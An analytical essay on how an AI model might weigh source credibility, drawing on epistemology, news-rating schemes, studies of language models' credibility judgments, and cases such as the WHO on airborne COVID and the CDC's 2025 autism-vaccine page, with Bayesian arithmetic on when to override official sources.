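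Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while her rival leaves some unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first expert knows more, even if he can't judge the answers. Goldman gives less weight to speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

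Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But if nearly all company reports are favourable, a reader learns little from another favourable one.

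Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist for citizens with a high school education and access to the web. It covers expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, meaning a willingness to answer to other inquirers. She ranks expertise on eight levels, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from unrelated fields on the third level and the leaders of the field at the top. A Nobel laureate in physics therefore ranks low on vaccines. A person's word gains weight most steeply once they regularly publish research in the field. To judge honesty, she looks for conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading statistics and misrepresentation of opponents. Responsible scientists share their data, submit work to peer review and respond to criticism.

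One of Anderson's warning signs, which she calls dialogic irrationality, is visible in the text of an argument. She imagines someone who denies evolution and asserts that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes six extinct animals in the line leading to modern whales, and the denier just repeats his claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered. But this test detects only crude evasion. If the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed because he had responded to the evidence.

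A model that has only the documents in front of it can apply these tests in part.

| Test | What the documents can reveal | What the model must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Response to criticism | Whether each side addresses the other's points | Whether the answers are true |
| Expertise | The qualifications an author claims | Whether they are genuine, and what specialists think of the author |
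| Bias | Declared funding, or an obvious sales pitch | Payments that nobody declared |
| Honesty | A misquotation, if the original is also in the set | Past fraud or retractions |
| Past record | Little, unless a document logs earlier claims and outcomes | Earlier claims and whether they were true |

With a search tool, the model can look up degrees and publications, as Anderson expects citizens to do. These are informative only if the field is sound. A diploma in astrology, for example, shows only that astrologers approve of its holder. Goldman points out that a credential reflects agreement with the people who award it, because those people certify candidates who have mastered the field's methods and accepted facts.

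### Three rankings in daily use

Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. A source qualifies after two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment. Editors make their cases, someone sums up the outcome, and the list records the source as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. Editors discourage nearly all use of the worst sources, which have included the *Daily Mail* since 2017.

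Some entries divide a source by subject or date. Fox News has a separate entry for its coverage of politics and science. By early 2024, the technology site CNET had entries for three periods, because editors lowered its rating after a change of owner in 2020 and again after it began publishing AI-written articles in late 2022. A single score would have been too low for CNET's old reviews or too high for its newer ones.

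The method depends on which volunteers take part, and critics accuse them of political bias. It also covers only sources that people have disputed, so a model that treated absence from the list as a bad sign would underrate most of the world's academic journals. A low rating can also be slow to change when it is out of date, because editors who have stopped citing a newspaper have fewer occasions to notice that it has improved.

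Doctors rank medical evidence by the method used to produce it rather than by its publisher. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, usually rank first, followed by randomised trials, studies that observe people without assigning treatments, reports of individual cases and, last, expert opinion. Randomisation matters because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, a trial that had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo found more heart disease among those taking the hormones. Women who chose hormones in the earlier studies had tended to be healthier and wealthier already, though later analyses suggested that the age at which women started treatment also mattered.

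GRADE, a system that the World Health Organization and many other health bodies use, takes this hierarchy as a starting point. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as poor design or inconsistent results, or raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. These adjustments allow for cases such as parachutes, for which a satirical 2003 review in the *British Medical Journal* found no randomised trials.

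A top-ranked method can still give a wrong answer if its data are bad. In 2021, reviews reported that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19. That July, a preprint server withdrew one influential trial, from Egypt, after a student found serious problems in its text and data. When Andrew Hill and colleagues repeated their review without the suspect trials, the apparent effect on survival disappeared. A model can usually identify a study's method from the text, which makes this ranking easy to apply, but it still has to rely on the researchers' account of what they did.

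Rating companies score whole news sites. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* advertises scores for more than 35,000 sources and names AI providers among its users. Its staff score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. Under its long-standing weights, a site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering information responsibly, and another 25 for labelling advertisements and disclosing its owners, managers and writers. A site that failed only the test for false content would keep 78 points, which is above the score of 60 below which NewsGuard has advised caution. Such a site would probably fail other tests too, but the score measures journalistic practice rather than how often a site is right. Publishers can raise it by, for instance, introducing a corrections policy.

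The company Ad Fontes Media scores a site from ratings of its individual articles. At least three analysts, with left, right and centre views, rate each article. Poor sites often reprint Associated Press reports, so a model that relied on any site-wide score would distrust an accurate report because of where it found it.

### What agreement among raters proves

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of quality ratings for news sites, which together covered 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers statistically estimated the missing ratings, a single combined score accounted for 68% of the variation. Reuters was at the top of the scale and the health site Natural News at the bottom. Raters disagreed more about some sites in between. On a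 scale from 0 to 1, the progressive site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the raters agree because they detect real differences in quality. That is plausible, but raters can also agree because they copy each other or share a bias. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, is a list of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check gave low credibility ratings, so some of its agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check was guaranteed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pooling ratings doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* later pooled ratings for 24,000 sites. Science Feedback included a ranking of the world's leading universities in the data and gave every university on it the maximum score, which treated academic prestige as a measure of credibility.

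When rating the credibility of news sites, language models agree with each other much more than with human raters. In the 2025 version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2023), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from their addresses alone. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the human ratings.

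A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the site's true quality, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. If quality accounts for a fraction *q* of the variation in scores and the shared error for a fraction *s*, then

$$r_{\text{model, model}} = q + s \qquad r_{\text{model, truth}} = \sqrt{q}$$

If the human ratings were exactly right, a correlation of 0.50 would make *q* 0.25, and a correlation of 0.79 would then make *s* 0.54. Shared error would account for more than twice as much of the models' agreement as quality would. This is only an illustration, because the human ratings aren't exactly right. The same formula applies to the human raters, so their agreement gives the sum of *q* and *s*, and nobody can separate the two without an independent measure of the truth.

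Training text is a likely cause of the errors that models share. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of news sites that they saw in training, and different companies probably train on much of the same text. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address differs only in its ending. Smaller models made more mix-ups like this, while larger ones more often declined to rate obscure sites. Compared with the human ratings, seven of the nine favoured left-leaning sites over right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a political independent brought its ratings closer to the human ones, so the scores depend partly on the prompt.

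Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.41, between models' ratings and reference scores. Both teams used the scores that Lin's team compiled, so neither can say whether the models or the human raters were closer to the truth where they differed.

### Why scoring a record is hard

A direct measure of credibility would be how often a source has been right. Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best evidence, but the novice can't score a record without knowing which claims were true. His solution is to wait until anyone can check the claims. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city will be able to see on the day. A source that keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy.

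This works well for weather and election results, but badly for the opening date of a bridge, which no future event will reveal. It also takes many checked claims. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 80%. A researcher would need about 200 checked claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Separate scores for history, medicine and sport would require about 200 claims from each source in each subject.

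Software can try to estimate which answers are true and how reliable each source is at the same time. A simple method treats the most common answer to each question as true, scores every source against those answers, gives the high scorers more weight, and repeats. This method can fail when sources copy each other. For example, if two websites check the archives and give the right dates for ten bridges, while three others copy a single list with four errors, the most common answers are the ones on the copied list. The copiers then score 100% and the careful sites score 60%, the reverse of their true accuracy. Giving the copiers more weight makes the mistake harder to undo.

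### How far a good record reaches

Even an accurate record covers only some kinds of question. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. An article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built moved a net 36% of its readers towards its conclusion when attributed to Oppenheimer and none when attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, 89% trusted *Fortune* and 21% trusted a film gossip columnist, yet the columnist moved 17% of readers and *Fortune* 13%.

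With about 30 readers for each version, the gap on cinemas amounts to one student, so it doesn't show that the columnist was more persuasive. But students trusted *Fortune* far more in general, and that didn't make it more persuasive on cinemas, perhaps because they expected a film columnist to know about the subject. Four weeks later, their scepticism had faded as they stopped connecting the articles with their sources. A model that reproduces a claim from training without its source is in much the same position.

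Models' changing preferences among journals suggest that they also adjust their trust to the subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan of Stanford University tests how they do this for spiritual and scientific claims, using GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Guan began with vague New Age statements, including one about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". In an earlier experiment across 24 countries, people had found such statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. In the sample of 301 participants that Guan used, the physicist's average rating was 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader's was 3.69. Each model rated the statements twice, once as itself and once in the role of those participants. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve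 combinations and the two speakers equally in the other two. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with words like "entropy", the statements were just as meaningless, but the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve combinations, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models seem to have judged credibility by whether the vocabulary suited the speaker, though Guan tested only two statements of each kind.

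The next study tested how confidence changes when a trusted expert admits not knowing how something works. Hearing "It's a mystery" lowered people's confidence by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, their confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but changed by no more than 0.25 for religious ones. Asking three of the models again, with no expert, moved their answers by at most 0.13. When answering as themselves, the models started with little confidence in religious beliefs, so a general unwillingness to doubt religion doesn't explain the small change.

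The last study bears most directly on track records. Guan invented a village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week. Each model saw a 20-week log in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. It then rated, from 0 to 100, how much it believed explanations of local events that one of the men endorsed. For example, a summer fever might come from nearby goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was about 0 to 6 points. The sixth model, Llama, used the record for new river forecasts but hardly at all for anything else.

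The models' initial doubt about spirits doesn't fully explain this. Four of those five models gave the spiritual explanations a probability of 4% to 7% when nobody endorsed them. That left room for a large increase, since by Bayes' rule, an endorsement from a source that is right 90% of the time would raise the probability of a yes-or-no claim from 5% to 32%. Guan also told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting probabilities to between 26% and 63%. The gap closed in Qwen but remained in the other four models.

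The forecaster's account of his method mattered too. If he credited a river spirit rather than a marked post in the water, every model gave his record less weight when judging natural explanations, by roughly 5 to 18 points. Only Sonnet, in the village where spirits exist, gave it much more weight when judging spiritual claims, with the effect rising from 3 points to 14.

Guan concludes that models distinguish more sharply between spiritual and natural knowledge than people do, though the village study had no human participants. A river forecaster's record is poor evidence about both ghosts and what causes a fever, yet the models gave it considerable weight on the fever. They may be too generous with natural claims rather than too strict with spiritual ones. The experiment can't settle this because the story never reveals the true causes.

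### Imitating the marks of credibility

A visible mark of credibility is useful only while weak sources mostly lack it. Suppose 80% of careful websites list references and 20% of careless ones do. References are then four times as common on careful sites, a likelihood ratio of 4. If owners of careless sites learn that references attract AI search tools, and the share of those sites with references rises to 70%, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1.

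Website owners have good reason to add signs of credibility to their pages. In *GEO* (2023), Pranjal Aggarwal, Vishvak Murahari and colleagues rewrote web pages and measured how much of an AI search engine's answer drew on each one. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%, while stuffing it with keywords did little. Adding citations more than doubled the visibility of pages that ranked fifth in the search results, while the top-ranked page lost visibility. An owner can make all these changes without doing new research.

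Other evidence suggests that style matters less. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed on contested questions. The models mostly followed the pages most relevant to the question and largely ignored whether a page had scientific references or a neutral tone. The two results concern different things, since a page can supply much of an answer's text without deciding which side the answer takes. But a writer can easily imitate relevance too, by repeating the user's likely question in the page's heading. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) found that models associate the credibility of news outlets with particular linguistic features, which a writer can also copy.

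Some imitators copy a whole identity. From 2022, a Russian campaign known as Doppelganger cloned the websites of *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde*, the *Guardian* and other outlets at slightly different addresses. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains the campaign had used, including a copy of the *Washington Post*'s. Fraudsters also copy the websites of real academic journals, charge authors a fee and publish their papers without review. Anna Abalkina, who tracks these hijacked journals, found that 67 had entered Scopus, a major index of research, by September 2023. A paper in one of them would appear to meet Anderson's requirement of peer review.

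These frauds were aimed at people, so they don't show how often they would deceive models. A program can catch a cloned newspaper site by comparing its address with the real one. A model that relies on memory may miss it, given that five models confused two organisations whose addresses differed only in the ending. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could set up fake sites that review news outlets, so that models learn false reputations in training.

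Forecasting records are harder to fake, because nobody can add a correct forecast after the event if the original dates are public. But someone could open 1,024 accounts and use each to post a different combination of answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions. One account would get all ten right, and if the owner deleted the rest, a model would see only a perfect record.

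## When should an official source lose to an unofficial one?

A claim on a government agency's website has a mark of credibility that is hard for outsiders to fake, but the claim can still be false. A model that ranks government sources highest, as most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested did, will then tend to repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. Critics of official bodies also make mistakes, so the model needs some way to tell when to believe a critic over the official source.

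### The case for official sources

Official bodies can collect evidence that their critics can't. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The researchers found no significant difference in autism risk between children who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and those who hadn't. They worked at a state institute and used national registers, which no parent or campaigner could have assembled.

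Several people also usually review an official statement before publication. If it is wrong, courts, legislators and journalists can demand an explanation, and the agency has to correct it under its own name. People who post anonymously don't have to have their posts reviewed, explain their errors or correct them.

These are reasons to trust a procedure, and an agency's name is only evidence that the procedure took place. Suppose an agency's health pages are right 95% of the time when its scientists write and review them, and 60% of the time when someone bypasses the scientists. For a yes-or-no question, the likelihood ratio of a page falls from 19 to 1.5 even though the page still carries the agency's name. That is the same ratio as for a single social media post about the bridge.

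### Error and capture

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. The next day, a WHO scientific brief cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had reported no airborne transmission. This was weak support for such a firm statement, because investigators who mostly trace close contacts will find few infections at a distance even if they happen. Earlier that month, a singer with symptoms had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State. Of the 61 people there, 53 turned out to have confirmed or probable COVID-19, which is hard to explain by droplets alone.

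In July, the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, to take airborne spread seriously. Three days later, the WHO accepted that it couldn't rule out spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In April 2021, it added inhaling airborne particles to its public description of how people catch the virus, and that December it added the word "airborne".

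A model answering questions in April 2020 had no proof that the WHO was wrong to say COVID-19 was not airborne, but it could have found reasons to doubt the claim. The WHO could defensibly say there was little evidence of airborne spread, but that didn't justify ruling it out. The objectors included specialists in how particles move through air, which was the point in dispute. Agreement between national health agencies was weaker evidence than it seemed, since many took their guidance from the WHO. Japan's government, which had studied its own outbreaks, was already warning people in March to avoid closed spaces.

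An official body can also be wrong because someone benefits from the error. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews research on how special interests influence the state. In the narrow sense, capture means that regulated companies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Companies often hold information that a regulator needs, and they can offer its staff well-paid jobs later. Dal Bó also covers opposing arguments, such as that an official who hopes for an industry job may regulate well to show their expertise. So a link to industry is a reason to check an agency's claims more carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

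After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding. It grounded the aircraft a day later. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. The foreign regulators had acted mainly as a precaution, before they knew what had caused the crash. Their decisions showed that bodies with the same job, and less reason to protect Boeing, had read the situation differently, but didn't prove that the aircraft had a defect.

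### Political control

Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. Its web page *Autism and Vaccines*, dated 30 December 2024, added that researchers had found no links between autism and any vaccine ingredient. The CDC replaced the page on 19 November 2025. According to the new version, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence, because research has "not ruled out" that infant vaccines play some part in autism.

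The change seems to have bypassed the CDC's usual procedure. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, said he had ordered it himself, according to KFF Health News. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without the relevant staff. A former CDC chief medical officer also said the agency's scientists were not involved, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

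New evidence doesn't explain the change either. The page's timeline of official reviews ends in 2021, so all of them were available to whoever wrote the previous version. The page discusses a more recent Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, but that study reported no increased risk, and the page relies on a few figures from its supplement rather than on that result. It doesn't cite the study of 650,000 children. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), a fact-check from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, concluded that the revised page was the misleading one.

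Parts of the page are accurate, which makes it harder for a model to handle than a plain falsehood. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, so the old blanket statement went further than direct studies of that vaccine did. But no vaccine could meet a standard that requires ruling out any link, because a study can only limit how large an effect could be. In the Danish MMR study, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 15% lower risk of autism to a 2% higher one. A tiny effect is compatible with that range, but an effect large enough to explain much of the rise in diagnoses is not. For infant vaccines as a group, CDC's own researchers reported in 2013 that children exposed to more of the immune-stimulating substances in vaccines had no higher risk of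 autism. A model that checked the page sentence by sentence could find most of it correct and still mislead a parent.

The agency has edited the page since, again for political reasons. The heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. At first, the asterisk led to a notice that the phrase remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote had helped confirm Kennedy. In July 2026, the CDC replaced the notice with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called the change a sign of good faith, meant to win his support for the nominee to lead the agency. He then backed the nominee but told CNN that the page was still wrong, as Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines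 and Autism* found that the page still relied on a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May. The page still cited the study in September.

Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026. Other institutions have kept to the earlier view. The WHO considered research published through 2025 and again found no causal link. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued its own vaccine schedule for 2026, which a dozen major medical organisations endorsed, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity*. The CDC's own site was inconsistent for a time. The day after the change, The Washington Times (2025) found another page on the site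 stating that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism".

KFF reports that a federal judge suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the committee that recommends vaccines and put recent changes to the childhood vaccine schedule on hold. The ruling did not, however, change the autism page.

A search assistant that prefers the newest official statement will get this case wrong. That preference is usually sensible, because agencies mostly revise their pages when the evidence changes, and it would have helped with the WHO's statements on airborne spread. A model trained before November 2025 would have learned the CDC's old position and would find the new one when it searched. Date and source both favour the new page, so the model would have to check why the CDC made the change.

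Some evidence suggests that models resist this falsehood. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the authority and the evidence behind debunked claims, including one that childhood vaccines cause autism. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, moved towards these claims only when authority and evidence were both high, and then only slightly. The CDC's page has that combination, since it carries the name of a high authority and a list of references. But the experiment didn't use that page, and the blunt claim it tested is easier to reject than the page's wording, "studies have not ruled out".

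Political control is more thorough where the press isn't free. On 30 December 2019, the Wuhan eye doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat about seven cases of SARS. State television then reported that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January police reprimanded Li for making false statements. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the new disease could pass between people. The virus was a new relative of SARS, not SARS itself, but Li's colleagues would have been safer believing him than the official reassurances.

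Twenty state newspapers that all deny an outbreak may be repeating one instruction, so they count as one source. Even that source's denial may be very weak evidence. If a state outlet would deny an outbreak with probability 0.95 when there is none and 0.9 when there is one, its denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favor of no outbreak. An admission can be much stronger evidence. If the outlet would report an outbreak with probability 0.1 when there is one and 0.01 when there isn't, its report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of an outbreak. The same outlet may also be reliable on train times, so a single credibility ranking shouldn't cover everything it publishes.

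Models may have absorbed some of this material in training. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This finding is a correlation, but preferring official-sounding sources would not weaken the pattern and might strengthen it.

### People whom official bodies didn't ask

In February 2020, a joint mission of the WHO and China reported that people with mild COVID-19 typically recovered in about two weeks. By May, many people who had never been ill enough for hospital were describing symptoms that had lasted much longer. Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases in Liverpool, wrote about his seven weeks of illness for the *BMJ*. A group of patients published a survey of 640 people with lingering symptoms, and on 20 May the archaeologist Elisa Perego used the hashtag #LongCovid on Twitter. The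 WHO published a clinical definition of the condition in October 2021. Felicity Callard and Perego argued that year, in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, that patients had made the illness visible by finding each other online.

The early official figures left out something the patients knew, because nobody was following most mild cases for long. The patients could report very reliably whether they were still ill, but they were much less able to tell how common the condition was or what caused it. They recruited survey respondents through online support groups, and only about a quarter of those respondents had tested positive for the virus.

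Prejudice can lead hearers to give people like this less credibility than they deserve, which Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her main example is from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. By failing to treat him as someone who knows what happened, the jurors wrong him and reach a false verdict.

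The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out in 1989 that some people go unheard even when others appear to speak for their group. She discusses five Black women who sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off the newest staff. The court noted that the company had hired women before 1964, though they were white, and refused to treat Black women as a group with its own claim. Unofficial sources can also leave people out. The respondents to the long COVID survey were mostly white, female and American, so a model that treated their answers as "the patients' view" could miss what other patients knew.

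Together, these ideas support an argument against always ranking official sources first:

1. A hearer should give a speaker's word the weight that the speaker's reliability on the subject warrants.
2. Prejudice leads institutions to give some groups less weight than that, including on subjects those groups know well.
3. Official records reflect what institutions chose to hear, and models learn from those records and from writing that defers to them.
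4. So on those subjects, a model that ranks official sources first will give these groups too little weight.

The third premise needs the most support. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which people found men more credible than women, yet most of the models they tested slightly preferred women. A model's prejudices therefore need not match those of the society that produced its training text. Other models gave lower scores to statements from "a person from China", which shows that such prejudices can exist, but a developer has to measure them before correcting for them.

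Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a model should stop unfairly discounting marginalised sources, not that it should rank them above official ones on every subject. Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time about which safety rules a factory ignores, but prejudice leads a model to treat her as right only 60% of the time. Correcting the mistake raises her report's likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 4. An official inspection with a ratio of 9 still outweighs her report, but two such witnesses who report independently have a combined ratio of 16 and outweigh the inspection. Without the correction, their combined ratio would be only 2.25. The correction gives her no advantage on the opening date of a bridge, where she may know no more than anyone else.

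Some feminist philosophers go further and argue that people at the bottom of an institution can see things about it that people at the top can't. That is plausible for the factory, and it would justify giving the witness's account a high weight there, because the witness is in a position to know. But the argument applies only to particular subjects.

### When the dissenters were wrong

In February 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The evidence came from twelve children, and the study turned out to be fraudulent, as Scott notes in *The CDC Rewrites Its Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*. British health officials maintained throughout that the vaccine was safe. Many parents believed Wakefield instead, and the share of young children in England who had the vaccine fell from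 about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Fifteen years later, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the vaccine had been proven to cause autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025).

A model that had learned to favour outsiders would have failed here. Wakefield presented himself as someone who listened to parents whom other doctors had dismissed, and the parents were often right about when they first noticed a change in their child. But children get the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable. In a country where 6,000 children born each year are autistic, 90% of them have the vaccine soon after their first birthday, and parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the following year, about 450 families a year would see the first signs within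 a month of the injection, even if it had no effect. Those families' reports could all be accurate about the timing and still be no evidence about the cause.

Morgellons is a less famous case that at first resembled long COVID. From 2002, people who met online described fibres that seemed to grow from their skin, and complained that doctors dismissed them. In 2012 the CDC reported on 115 people with the condition. It found no infection, and most of the fibres it analysed were cotton, probably from clothing. The patients were suffering, as the long COVID patients were, but they were wrong about where the fibres came from.

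### How accurate an override rule has to be

Suppose a developer writes a rule that makes a model reject an official claim when certain warning signs appear. In this invented example, the official body is wrong on 50 of 1,000 disputed claims. The rule catches 30 of those mistakes, and the model gives the right answer each time. Whether the rule helps depends on how many of the 950 correct claims it also rejects.

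| The rule misfires on | Mistakes it fixes | New mistakes | Total mistakes (50 without the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of correct claims | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 2% of correct claims | 30 | 19 | 39 |

The first version catches most of the official body's errors and leaves 90% of its correct claims alone, but it still more than doubles the number of mistakes. Someone who tested the two versions only on famous official blunders would find them equally good. The rule adds as many mistakes as it removes when it wrongly rejects 30 of the 950 correct claims, or about 3.2%.

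The general condition follows from Bayes' rule. If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps when

$$\frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{official claim wrong})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{official claim right})} > \frac{P(\text{official claim right})}{P(\text{official claim wrong})}$$

The right-hand side is 950/50 = 19. The left-hand side is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the first version and 0.6/0.02 = 30 for the second. The more reliable the body is, the stronger the warning signs have to be. For a state news agency that is wrong on 300 of 1,000 disputed claims, the threshold is 2.3. The first version, which did harm in the earlier case, would fix 180 of the agency's mistakes and add 70.

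Two weak signs that an official source is wrong can justify overriding it when neither would alone. Suppose each sign appears with 60% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, independently of the other. A rule that requires both signs would override 36% of wrong claims and 1% of right ones. Among 1,000 official claims, 50 of them wrong, it would fix 18 mistakes and add 9.5 on average, while a rule based on either sign alone would add more mistakes than it fixed. If the signs tend to appear together for some unrelated reason, such as a wave of hostile press coverage, the benefit shrinks or disappears.

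The rule may reject a false official claim and then adopt a different falsehood. If the 2% version found the right answer for only 20 of the 30 official errors it caught, it would fix 20 mistakes and add 19, so it would hardly be worth using. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If missing an official error were five times as harmful as creating a new one, even the 10% version would be worth using. For vaccines, creating a new error could easily be more harmful, because a model that wrongly overrode sound advice could leave children without protection.

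### Signs that could justify an override

The cases suggest three signs that a model could look for at the time, without knowing how the story ends.

| Official position | Was it right? | Breaks with the body's own evidence | Peer institutions disagree | Objectors well placed to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO on airborne spread, March 2020 | No | No | A little | Yes |
| FAA on the 737 MAX, 12 March 2019 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
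| CDC on vaccines and autism, November 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wuhan officials on the outbreak, early January 2020 | No | No | No | Yes |
| WHO on recovery from mild COVID-19, spring 2020 | No | No | No | Yes |
| British officials on MMR, 1998 | Yes | No | No | No |
| CDC on Morgellons, 2012 | Yes | No | No | No |

An official body's break with its own evidence is probably the easiest sign for a model to check, because the model can compare the old page with the new one and look for studies published in between. The break should count against the body only if its conclusion changed and the evidence didn't. Otherwise, agencies would lose credibility for responding to new evidence, as the WHO would have for its revisions on airborne spread. The sign is stronger if there are reports that the responsible staff took no part in the change, or if the page still cites a retracted study.

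Disagreement between institutions counts as disagreement among peers only if they have comparable standing and reached their views independently. The American College of Pediatricians, for example, is a small advocacy group with a name much like that of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has about 67,000 members. A model that counted names could conclude that the profession is split when it hardly is.

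The column on objectors is the least reliable, although it matches the outcome in every row. It depends on judging who was well placed to know, which is much easier in hindsight. Many people in 1998 thought that a doctor with a paper in *The Lancet* was well placed. A stricter column would list exactly what the objectors could observe. Patients can observe how long they have been ill, and a hospital doctor can observe that several patients have the same unusual pneumonia, but parents can't observe what caused their child's autism. Objectors who publish their data also let others check it, whereas Wakefield's critics could check his only after years of investigation.

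Seven cases can't show that a rule misfires rarely enough, particularly when the signs it relies on came from those same cases. To be 95% confident that the misfire rate was below the break-even point in the invented example, a developer would have to test the rule on at least 94 disputed claims where the official body was right and see no misfires. Most of those would be dull cases that histories of official failure leave out, such as a groundless complaint about a registry's date.

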